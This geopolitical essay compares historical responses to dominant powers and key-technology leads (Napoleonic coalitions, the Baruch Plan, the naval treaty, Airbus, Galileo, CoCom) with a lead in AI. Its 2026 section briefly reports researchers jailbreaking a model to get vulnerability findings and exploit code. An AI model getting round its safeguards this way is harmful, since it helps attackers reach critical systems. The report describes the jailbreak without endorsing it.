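The historian Paul Schroeder argued in two works of 1994 that during the wars of 1792 to 1815, states often joined the stronger side or hid from the conflict. Some tried to *transcend* it, by which he meant replacing the struggle with rules that everyone accepted. In Fiammenghi's summary, Schroeder held that balancing was not the most common choice under any definition. His argument challenges the theory in a case that should favour it, since much of Europe was overrun by France and Britain led five coalitions against the French. The political scientists Richard Rosecrance and Chih-Cheng Lo built on Schroeder's history in 1996, arguing that Napoleon kept his opponents apart by combining extreme threats with rewards for staying out.

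Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, replied that most of these states made terms with France only after France had beaten or invaded them. He listed ten times that a country left a British-led coalition, and these cases fall into three groups.

| Why the country left | Occasions |
|---|---|
| Defeat or heavy losses in battle | Prussia after its Rhineland campaigns and after Jena; Austria after Hohenlinden and after Austerlitz; Russia after Friedland |
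| Invasion, occupation or the threat of it | Spain twice; Portugal once |
| Politics | Prussia over the division of Poland; Russia under a tsar hostile to Britain |

Force or the threat of force therefore explains eight of the ten departures. Whiteneck says that France gave Spain the choice to "join or die", and he does not count submitting on those terms as bandwagoning.

Some of his classifications are questionable. He lists Prussia as leaving a coalition in 1800, but does not name it among the members of the 1798–1802 coalition. He attributes its absence to exhaustion after earlier defeats, but staying out while Austria and Russia fought is what Schroeder calls hiding, whatever the reason. Prussia also accepted Hanover from Napoleon early in 1806, months before fighting him, which fits Schroeder's account better.

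Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. Austria made peace with France after each of four lost wars and then joined a fifth. Historians can read this record as repeated accommodation or repeated resistance, depending on whether they count the peace treaties or the wars.

Whiteneck uses two small games to explain why states changed sides. Austria, which stands for any continental power, either joins the coalition or stays out. France either offers Austria a reward or threatens to punish it. Each country ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In the table, Austria's ranking comes first and France's second.

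| British support | Austria's choice | France offers a reward | France threatens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not active | Stays out | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Not active | Joins | 4, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Active | Stays out | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Active | Joins | 2, 1 | 4, 2 |

France does better by threatening, whatever Austria does, so Austria should expect threats. Without active British support, Austria prefers staying out (2) to joining (1). If Britain sends money, ships and troops, Austria prefers joining (4) to staying out (1). Austria dislikes French domination in both games, and British help changes only how it can respond. This is why Whiteneck describes the campaigns against France as short-term balancing within a longer trend, in which European states gradually bandwagoned with Britain.

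The rankings also show how being untrustworthy hurt France. With Britain active, France would rather reward Austria and keep it out (3) than threaten it and see it join (2). Austria would rather stay out with a reward (3) than join despite one (2), so it would accept a reward it could rely on. But once Austria stayed out, France would do better still by threatening it after all (4), so Austria has no reason to believe the offer. If France had been able to bind itself to its promises, it would have kept this coalition from forming. Whiteneck chose the rankings to fit the events, so they illustrate his explanation without testing it.

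Napoleon also tried to organise Europe against Britain, the leading sea and trading power, through the Continental System, which was meant to close the Continent to British trade. According to Whiteneck, it provoked political and economic rebellion almost immediately, and by 1808 British troops were fighting alongside rebels in Spain and Portugal. The embargo lasted only where France could enforce it, whereas coalitions against France, which had the strongest army, formed again after each defeat.

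### The United States after 1991

After the Soviet Union collapsed, no other state could match American military power. Other states did not ally against the United States, though many scholars expected them to. The French foreign minister, Hubert Védrine, said in 1999 that his country's entire foreign policy aimed at a world with several centres of power, but France remained an American ally.

The political scientist Christopher Layne writes that the United States pursued primacy even though hegemons seemed always to provoke coalitions that defeated them. He reports that supporters of the policy thought the United States would be an exception. They believed that other states could not offset its lead and, because American hegemony was benevolent, had no reason to try.

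Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth developed the argument about size in *World Out of Balance* (2008). States balance against the strongest power when they have some hope of success, and they lose that hope once its lead is large enough. Free riding and geography also protect the United States. The other great powers are close together in Europe and Asia, so one that armed itself to match Washington would alarm its neighbours long before it succeeded.

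Fiammenghi combines this argument with the older theory. At first, a state that gains power becomes safer, because it can deter rivals and attract allies. As it grows stronger, it begins to frighten other states, so its allies defect, its opponents mobilise and it becomes less safe. Eventually no combination of states can defeat it, so the others have to side with it and it becomes safer again. On this account, the United States had passed the dangerous stage by the 1990s.

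Stephen Walt's explanation is that the United States posed little threat to the other great powers. In *The Origins of Alliances* (1987), he argued that the threat a state poses depends on its total power, its nearness, its ability to attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. The United States was enormously strong, but oceans separated it from the other great powers and it showed little interest in taking their territory. Levy and Thompson reach a similar conclusion based on the kind of power the United States holds, as the leading naval and trading state.

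All three explanations fit the fact that no alliance formed, so that fact doesn't show which is right, but they differ about what would produce one. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, other states will balance when the American lead shrinks. If Walt is right, a coalition could form even while the lead stays the same, if American behaviour becomes more threatening. People who want a more modest American foreign policy already worry that pursuing global hegemony overextends the country and provokes other powers to counterbalance it, according to a summary by Defense Priorities (2024), an American organisation that favours restraint.

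Robert Pape and T. V. Paul argued in 2005 that other states had already begun *soft balancing* against the United States. Soft balancing is the use of diplomacy, international institutions and economic agreements to frustrate a stronger state without a military alliance. The standard example is French, German and Russian opposition to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Supporters of the idea say that these powers wanted to restrain the United States but avoided arms races and alliances because they did not fear for their survival.

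Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander replied that this behaviour was identical to ordinary diplomatic friction. The wider objection, as Kaufman and colleagues describe it, is that the concept has been stretched to cover something quite different. If every quarrel with the United States counts as balancing, no evidence could show that states had failed to balance. A better test is whether France would have opposed the same invasion by a much weaker country. If it would have, American power was not the reason for its opposition.

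The critics have the stronger theoretical argument. For the five governments in the example, though, what their response is called matters less than whether it works. They would use the same methods: joint refusals, common positions and agreements among themselves. The Iraq case is discouraging because three major powers opposed the invasion and failed to stop it.

### What the counts can miss

The five centuries of data cover only a few leading states. Britain led at sea for about two hundred years, but we learn less from two hundred annual observations of one island with much the same neighbours than we would from observing two hundred separate countries. Levy and Thompson also studied great powers, whereas most countries behind the leader in AI are middle powers, which are less able to resist and often need protection more.

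Parent and Rosato found that great powers have mostly preferred building up their own strength to forming alliances, so a leader may face strong resistance without facing a coalition. Some joint action is also hard to classify. In 1780, Russia, Denmark and Sweden formed a league to protect their merchant ships from seizure by the British navy. They wanted better terms from Britain, not to defeat it or replace it as the leading sea power. The league was closer to collective bargaining than to a wartime alliance, so a count of military coalitions could easily leave it out.

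Successful deterrence also distorts counts of alliances. Suppose ten states become strong enough to attempt hegemony. Six hold back because they expect a coalition, and three of the four that go ahead face one. Coalitions form against 30 percent of all ten states, or 75 percent of those that make the attempt, but a coalition or the expectation of one affects nine of the ten. Historians can identify wars that took place far more easily than ambitions that rulers gave up, so balancing may have more influence than any count of alliances suggests.

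### Is a lead in AI more like an army or a navy?

Levy and Thompson warned that their findings probably do not generalise beyond the European and global systems of the last five centuries. The comparison with AI is therefore useful for deciding what to look for, but not for estimating how likely states are to ally against the leader. Their question about what the leader can do to the other states still applies.

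The American lead currently looks more like sea power. The companies want customers rather than territory. Followers do better with access to the technology than without it, and many also want American help against a stronger neighbour. The naval pattern would then predict few coalitions against the leader and many separate arrangements with it, and these arrangements would become more common as the lead grew. The pattern also suggests that China would resist most, because sea powers threatened one another more than they threatened other states, and China is the only other state with developers near the frontier.

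The comparison with sea powers is weakest on influence inside other countries. A navy stayed mostly offshore, and a country that lost its overseas trade could still run its own ministries and factories. An AI model may operate inside those ministries and factories, so its supplier can disrupt a follower's domestic affairs by ending a contract. A model that is good at finding flaws in software could also help its owner attack another country's infrastructure without sending soldiers. Other states could tolerate sea powers because they stayed at a distance. Neither of these abilities amounts to conquest, but both give the leading state more direct influence inside other countries.

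If a technological lead approached a decisive strategic advantage, other governments might fear for their survival, much as they would when facing a dominant army. Based on the European pattern, they would then form a coalition, but only once the leader came close to hegemony. In Fiammenghi's last stage, however, states that have waited until the leader is too strong to oppose have to side with it. A coalition would therefore have to form after the leader came close to hegemony but before it became too strong to oppose.

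European states usually had time to form an alliance against a conquering army because conquest was public and slow. Austria lost four wars to France and was still able to fight a fifth. An AI developer can make its most important advances out of sight in a data centre while still selling useful products abroad. If its lead grows quickly, the states behind it may regard it as a valuable supplier until it is too strong to resist.

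Followers may also disagree about which comparison fits. Beijing could see the leader's AI model as a threat to its nuclear deterrent, while Tokyo or Delhi sees the same model as a source of growth and protection. Beijing would then want to stop the leader, while the others would want to keep buying from it on better terms. The coalitions against France also depended on British money and troops, and China is the only follower with the resources to play a similar part in AI. Japan and India would then have to rely on the neighbour whose army worries them most.

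## What did states do about earlier leads in a key technology?

Four cases are a better guide than wars against conquering armies to how governments respond to a rival's lead in a technology they also want: the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, the naval race that ended with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the European projects that produced Airbus and Galileo, and CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. These cases were chosen because they differ from one another. Followers simply accepted many other leads, which historians barely noticed, so the share of successes among these four doesn't show how often joint action works.

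### The American nuclear monopoly

From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* lists 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had warned that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

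The Soviet Union could not make the United States give up its atomic weapons, but it had ways to reduce the advantage they gave. Soviet troops remained in Europe while American forces were demobilising, and in August 1945 Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb. The Soviet Union could also refuse to join any system of international control, which would achieve little unless it covered Soviet mines and laboratories.

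Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents, presented the American proposal for international control of atomic energy to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech, describes an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security. The Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that made bomb material in dangerous quantities, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives. States could do harmless work, such as running research reactors, under licence. Inspection would then be fairly simple, because the existence of any dangerous plant that the Authority did not run would itself be a violation.

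Baruch took most of his plan from an earlier American report, which had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. His main addition was punishment for violations. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* explains that he wanted certain and immediate penalties that no permanent member of the UN Security Council could veto.

The plan would have taken effect in this order:

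1. States would agree on a treaty that set up the Authority and fixed the penalties.
2. The Authority would take control in stages, and the United States would release information and hand over its own activities as each stage required.
3. Once the whole system worked, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full know-how.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order five days later. Under his draft convention, signatories would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all existing stocks within three months, according to a cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). Only then would they consider how to check compliance. Gromyko also refused to give up the veto. Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the proposal disingenuous because it obscured the basic issue, inspection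 (*The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*).

Each government wanted the other to take the first dangerous step. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and give up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and to trust Washington to dispose of them later. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Even if the United States had destroyed a few bombs for each Soviet concession, it would have kept an advantage, because its scientists would still have known how to build more, while Soviet scientists would have stopped before they had learned.

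Most of the other states sided with the leader, the United States. Canada, Britain, China, Brazil and Mexico spoke in favour of the American approach on the day Gromyko presented the Soviet one. On 30 December the commission adopted a report containing the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council.

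A better order of stages might not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that the Soviet position did change. In November 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviets for their silence on control, and Stalin approved a call for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system. Stalin may have wanted only to look reasonable. The Soviet crash programme to build a bomb continued, and a Soviet diplomat had privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. American officials never considered concessions on the Authority or the order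 of the stages.

### Britain's separate bargain

Britain backed Baruch's plan in public while preparing to build its own bomb. It had once been ahead. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, but a year later Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible, advised Churchill that the work was too large for Britain and should move to the United States. Anderson worried that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". Brown, in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*, finds that he was right, because the Americans became reluctant to let British scientists join their project.

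The United States and Britain pooled their work on the atomic bomb again under the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after the defeat of Japan, and in November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum that called for "full and effective cooperation".

Truman and Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, soon disagreed about what those words meant, according to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Attlee wanted help with the plants Britain was about to build, but Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic scientific information. American negotiators also said they would have to register any new agreement with the United Nations, which might upset the talks on international control.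 The search for a joint agreement thus became a reason to refuse Britain a separate one. In August 1946 Congress settled the matter with the McMahon Act, which forbade sharing nuclear information even with close allies.

Britain still had uranium to bargain with. Under an arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States split new ore equally, so stocks piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. Washington reopened talks in November 1947 largely to get that ore. Under the understanding of January 1948, the United States received most of the new supply, and Britain reduced its stocks to what its own programme was using. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, which was less than it wanted. The exchanges went only as far as American law allowed, so Congress could keep them narrow.

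Britain had meanwhile decided to build the bomb alone. In October 1946 two economic ministers objected that the country could not afford £30–40 million for a uranium plant. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, answered that Britain had to have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". In January 1947 Attlee put the decision to a committee of six ministers that did not include the two objectors. *What's the Context?* (2022), a post on the British government's history blog, notes that the ministers went ahead against American wishes and at a cost Britain could not afford. NATO was not founded until 1949, so no other country had yet promised to protect Britain with atomic weapons.

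Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a thermonuclear device, which fell well short of its intended yield, in May 1957. In October 1957 President Eisenhower agreed to seek a change in the law, and in November a British hydrogen bomb yielded 1.8 megatons, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*. The United States and Britain signed a new agreement on 3 July 1958. The British bomb was probably not the only reason for the agreement, since the Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first satellite, about three weeks before Eisenhower agreed to seek the change. But Congress let the president share weapons data only with countries that had made "substantial progress" of their own, and Lowry (2018) observes that only Britain qualified. Within a year six other allies, including France and West Germany, signed more restricted agreements, according to a history in the nuclear archive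 of ICAAD, a human rights organisation.

The agreement is still in force. The Department of Energy's *The U.S.-U.K. Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024) calls it the most comprehensive of its kind that the United States has with any country, and an amendment that year removed the last ten-year time limit. The agreement also made Britain more dependent on the United States. Britain had won access to American nuclear technology by showing that it could manage alone, but it gradually lost that ability afterwards. In 1960 the British cabinet cancelled its own rocket, Blue Streak, and ordered an American missile, Skybolt, which Washington cancelled in December 1962. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan persuaded President Kennedy to sell him Polaris missiles instead. According to the British Academy's record of a meeting that month, one minister warned that the United States might cancel again if the two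 governments disagreed strongly, and another replied that Britain could not afford to build a reserve system from scratch.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the most important naval technology was the capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser). The American lead was mostly potential. Britain still had more completed ships, but the United States had sixteen large new ones planned or under construction and by far the most money to build more. Japan spent roughly a third of its national budget on its navy in 1921.

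Britain and Japan could threaten to keep building, and they had been allies since 1902. They could also offer the United States a way out of a race that Congress no longer wanted to fund. On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by offering to scrap thirty American ships, half of them still unfinished, and naming the ships he wanted the others to scrap in return. The treaty followed in less than three months. It set these ceilings for capital ships:

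| State | Tons | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

The five states also stopped building capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and limited new ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns.

Japan had asked for 70 percent of the American tonnage and received 60. Japanese planners believed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be about one and a half times as strong as the defender. The American fleet would be 1.43 times as large as Japan's at 70 percent, just below that threshold, and 1.67 times as large at 60 percent. American codebreakers had read the Japanese delegation's telegrams and knew that Tokyo would accept 60 if pressed. In exchange for accepting 60 percent, Japan got a freeze on new fortifications across much of the western Pacific,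 including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. This partly made up for the lower ratio, because a fleet without strong bases nearby would find it hard to fight in Japanese waters.

Britain, which owed the United States large war debts, gained naval equality with a rival that could have outbuilt it. The United States gained the same equality without paying for the ships. Britain and Japan bargained in Washington as separate powers, and another treaty, which included France and the United States, replaced their alliance. This removed a possible coalition against the United States. Under the new ceilings, the two allies would together have had eight tons of capital ships for every five the United States had.

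The Washington Naval Treaty had no inspectors. Each government had to tell the others when it laid down a replacement ship, how large it would be and when it was finished. Ships were easy to count because a battleship took years to build, parliaments voted money for it, and foreign naval attachés could watch much of the work. A ship's weight was harder to check, and Japan and Italy both built cruisers over the 10,000-ton limit without admitting it.

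That limit applied to each cruiser, not to their total number, so governments competed by building more of them. A conference in 1927 failed to stop this, but another in London in 1930 set totals for the United States, Britain and Japan. Many Japanese naval officers regarded that treaty as a humiliation, and a nationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted it. Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 and planned to expand further in Asia, so it wanted a navy that the United States could not outmatch. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The next year Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, behind screens that hid its size from foreign observers.

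The treaty lasted as long as each of the three main navies preferred it to an arms race. It broke down when a follower changed its aims, while the state best able to outbuild the others kept to the limits throughout. A coalition that secures limits on a leader in AI may therefore have to worry about its own members as well as the leader.

### Airbus

In the 1960s American companies made the great majority of jet airliners sold outside the Soviet bloc. Boeing and Douglas could spread the cost of a new design over hundreds of sales in the American market, while no European manufacturer had a home market that large. European governments had little to threaten the Americans with, but they could lend their own manufacturers money on terms no bank would offer and encourage their national airlines to buy the planes.

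Britain, France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to develop a wide-body airliner, the A300. Britain withdrew in 1969. By then Rolls-Royce had won a large engine order from Lockheed, an American competitor, and the British government doubted that the A300 would sell. France and Germany continued, founded Airbus Industrie in December 1970 and brought in Spain the following year. A private British company stayed on to make the wings. When Britain considered returning in 1978, Boeing invited its aircraft industry to build wings for the new 757 instead. Britain rejoined Airbus in 1979 with a 20 percent share, and British Airways ordered the 757 with Rolls-Royce engines.

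The A300 entered service in 1974, but Airbus sold almost none for well over a year in 1976 and 1977. It broke into the American market only after it lent Eastern Airlines four aircraft for a six-month trial. In 2003, thirty-six years after the first agreement, it delivered more airliners than Boeing for the first time. A 1990 study by Gellman Research Associates for the US Commerce Department estimated that governments had given Airbus about $13.5 billion in support, or about $26 billion counting the interest that commercial lenders would have charged. The department was a party to the dispute over that support. In 1992 the United States and the European Community agreed to limit direct government aid to a third of a new aircraft's development cost. The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2004, and the two sides fought over subsidies at the World Trade Organization until they declared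 a five-year truce in 2021.

The Airbus partners stayed together partly because each got factories and jobs in proportion to its share, so a government that left would have lost work that its voters could see. Europe still depended on American suppliers. The first A300s flew with American engines, and in 1972 the US government refused General Electric a licence to share the core of a military engine with its French partner. Presidents Nixon and Pompidou resolved the dispute the following year, and the resulting engine later powered many Airbus aircraft.

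### Galileo

The United States completed the Global Positioning System (GPS) in 1995 and let anyone use it free of charge. Until May 2000 the American military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, so an ordinary receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. Europeans could use GPS but had no guarantee that their access would continue. Their position was close to that of the five governments that depend on one American AI company.

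European states responded to the American lead in satellite navigation with Galileo, a system under civilian control. In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, warned European defence ministers in a letter that Galileo's signals could interfere with those American forces used. Several European governments already doubted that the project was worth its cost. President Chirac of France argued that without Galileo Europe would become a vassal of the United States, and in March 2002 European Union transport ministers released €450 million for development.

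The dispute over satellite signals gave Europe something to bargain with. The United States wanted to be able to jam other satellite signals in a war zone while its own forces kept using GPS. If the signals from Europe's Galileo system overlapped the American military signal, jamming one would jam both. The European Commission negotiated for the member states together, and the two sides signed an agreement in June 2004. Europe arranged its signals so that American forces could jam them separately. In return, the United States accepted Galileo and agreed that both systems would offer a common civilian signal, so that one receiver could use both.

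Planners had hoped that Galileo would enter service in 2008 and that private companies would pay most of the cost of deployment. The companies would not take the risk, so the EU took over the funding in 2007. It budgeted €3.4 billion for the years to 2013 and about €7 billion for the next seven, including a smaller system that improves GPS. Galileo began initial services in December 2016. To get the settlement with Washington twelve years earlier, Europe had needed a funded project and the technical ability to cause a problem, but not a working system.

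Galileo also shows how a shared system can discourage members from leaving. Anyone can use the free signal, but only participating governments are assured access to the encrypted service for police and armed forces. When Britain left the EU, it could no longer take full part in the secure side of the project. It announced that it would study building its own system, then dropped the plan in 2020.

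### CoCom

The fourth coalition, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), included the leader. The United States and several European allies set it up in Paris in November 1949, and it eventually had seventeen members, including Japan and West Germany. Members kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial products that none of them should sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' approval. The West was well ahead in computers and precision machine tools, and CoCom was meant to preserve that lead.

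The Soviet Union could offer orders to Western companies, and an American embargo did little if a German or Japanese firm sold the same machine. The United States therefore needed its allies' cooperation, which they could withhold. CoCom, the committee that coordinated Western export controls, had no treaty behind it and no power to punish anyone. Its members made decisions unanimously, and each enforced the rules under its own laws. In 1951 Congress threatened to end aid to countries that shipped forbidden goods, but presidents regularly granted exceptions because cutting off an ally would have helped the Soviet Union more than the shipment did.

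The members disagreed about trade from the start. Western Europe had traded with Eastern Europe before the war and needed those markets more than the United States did. Britain pressed for a much shorter list of restricted goods, which the members adopted in 1954. In 1957 it openly abandoned the stricter rules that applied to China, and Japan and others soon followed. The United States also sought exceptions. In the 1970s it asked for more than any other member, many of them for computers.

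The allies' worst quarrel began outside the committee in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop a pipeline that would carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. He forbade European companies to supply equipment made under American licences. The British, French, West German and Italian governments told their companies to honour the contracts. Europeans pointed out that Reagan was still letting American farmers sell grain to the Soviet Union. He lifted the ban in November after the allies agreed to study tighter controls.

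Individual firms also had reasons to cheat. Between 1982 and 1984, a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers, with controllers from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. The sale brought in about $17 million, while members of the US Congress put the cost of restoring the American advantage in the billions. They probably blamed the machines for too much, since a spy ring had already told the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could hear its submarines. But even a small fraction of their estimate would far exceed the seller's revenue, and others would bear nearly all of that cost. Olson and Zeckhauser described the same free riding in NATO, and governments face it again with today's export controls on chip-making equipment.

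CoCom lasted until March 1994. It slowed Soviet purchases and made them more expensive, but Soviet agents still stole or bought a lot of restricted technology through third countries. Nobody can say with confidence how many years it added to the Soviet lag. Members cooperated most closely on weapons and nuclear goods, where they agreed about the danger and had little trade to lose. After the Soviet collapse, they no longer shared a threat. Their next agreement, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gives no member a veto over another's exports.

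### Which conditions recur?

CoCom was the only case the leader organised. In the other cases, how well the followers did depended heavily on what they could do if the leader refused them.

| Case | The followers' alternative | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | A Soviet bomb, in secret development | Six months of talks | No limit; a second nuclear power |
| Britain | Its own bomb | Eleven years from decision to agreement | Privileged access, then dependence |
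| Naval treaty | Continued building by Britain and Japan | Under three months | Limits on all five navies for fourteen years |
| Airbus | European airliners, on public credit | Thirty-six years to overtake Boeing | A lasting competitor |
| Galileo | A funded satellite system | Two years to a settlement, fourteen to service | American acceptance and a common signal |

Britain got little from its past contributions and signed American assurances, and much more once it had its own bomb. Europe got a settlement once Galileo had money and a signal that caused problems for the United States. But having an alternative does not always lead to an agreement. The Soviet project gave Moscow a reason to avoid one, since Moscow expected to have a bomb soon and would have had to give it up first. An alternative helps followers bargain when they would rather have an agreement than their own system, whereas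 Stalin wanted the bomb itself.

Only the naval treaty limited the leader's own strength. The United States accepted it because Congress did not want to pay for the ships, the other navies accepted limits at the same time, and everyone could count battleships. Baruch's plan had none of these advantages. Its parties would have disarmed at different times, and nobody outside the Soviet Union could see how far the Soviet project had got. AI progress, like progress on the bomb, is harder for outsiders to track than the number of battleships.

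Legislatures mattered as much as diplomats. Congress in effect cancelled the nuclear cooperation that Roosevelt and Truman had promised Britain, then made it lawful again twelve years later. Congress also made the naval treaty possible because it was unwilling to pay for the fleet. A government that bargains with an American company and the White House would still have to consider Congress.

Cooperation lasted longest where members would lose something by leaving, such as Airbus factories or Galileo's secure signal. CoCom's members cheated and quarrelled because each gave up sales to produce security that all of them shared. The effort to exclude the Chinese company Huawei from telephone networks likewise imposed a visible cost on each country that joined.

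The comparison is least encouraging on timing, because late substitutes were still useful in the earlier cases. Airliners and satellites changed slowly, so Airbus and Galileo could survive long delays and still sell or use what they had built. Britain's bomb was still worth having in 1952, seven years after the first American one. An AI model that arrived seven years late would probably be worthless as a substitute, so followers in AI would need either an alternative they already have or a settlement well before the substitute is ready, as happened with Galileo.

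## How did other governments respond to the American lead in AI in 2026?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from two of the world's most capable AI models for eighteen days. America's allies had no equivalent models, so they had to bargain for access. They had to decide quickly whether to do so together or separately, and several tried both.

### The June cut-off

Anthropic introduced Mythos to only a handful of organisations in April 2026 because it thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a wider release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Mythos is unusually good at finding flaws in software, which a bank or power company could use to repair its systems and an attacker could use to break into them. Anthropic therefore supplied it to defenders through a restricted programme, Project Glasswing, and later announced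 that it would extend the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* that these organisations worked in sectors including health, communications, power and water. The French technology site Clubic lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among the countries. Up to this point, Anthropic chose its foreign partners itself.

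On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend all access by foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce's letter also required a licence to export the models, re-export them or transfer them within the country, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) reports that, by several accounts, this was the first export control on specific AI models rather than chips.

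Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available, which limited the damage. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost a tool they had built into their work. But Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it.

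The government acted because Amazon researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. Officials held several tense calls with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but his arguments did not persuade them, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

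The administration was already in dispute with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had responded by putting it on a supply-chain blacklist, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* recounts. The order applied to allies as fully as to China, although the allies had no part in either dispute.

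### Did Britain ask for an exemption?

According to several reports, Britain sought an exemption of its own. A source close to President Trump told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web. An administration official told the New York Post, in a story republished by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical". The German broadcaster DW and Clubic also report a refusal, but they may be relying on the same two newspapers.

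A spokesman for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, told Politico that Britain had made no such request, according to vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), a Russian report that includes both accounts. The accounts could both be true, since British officials could have pressed for access without making a formal request. The government would also have had a reason to deny asking if it expected a refusal. Britain therefore probably sought an exemption informally, but the evidence that it was refused comes from anonymous Americans.

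On 22 June, Chandler (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* that the European Union, like Britain, was lobbying for an exemption. American officials had indicated they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for Britain alone, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

The United States passed up a chance to divide its allies when it refused to favour one of them, and Clubic reports that several G7 delegations saw Britain's failure as a reason to seek a multilateral arrangement. For a few days, conditions for joint bargaining were unusually good. The allies had all lost access to the two models already, so they did not risk losing it by holding out, and there was no private deal on offer for which any of them could leave the group.

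### The Evian summit

The leaders of the G7 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan, joined by the EU) met at Evian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" with the United States. Europeans had long worried that Washington might have a "kill switch" for their technology, and Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026) treated the order as proof that it did.

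President Macron of France warned that if Washington could switch off access overnight, American AI companies would suffer too. Narendra Modi, the Indian prime minister and a guest at the summit, said democracies needed unrestricted access to advanced models to protect their critical infrastructure. On the Sunday before the summit, Carney had warned about relying too much on American providers, as Gillies and Ma (2026) report in *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*. At Evian he compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis. He meant that if a country's critical systems all depend on one model, they could all fail together, much as banks had.

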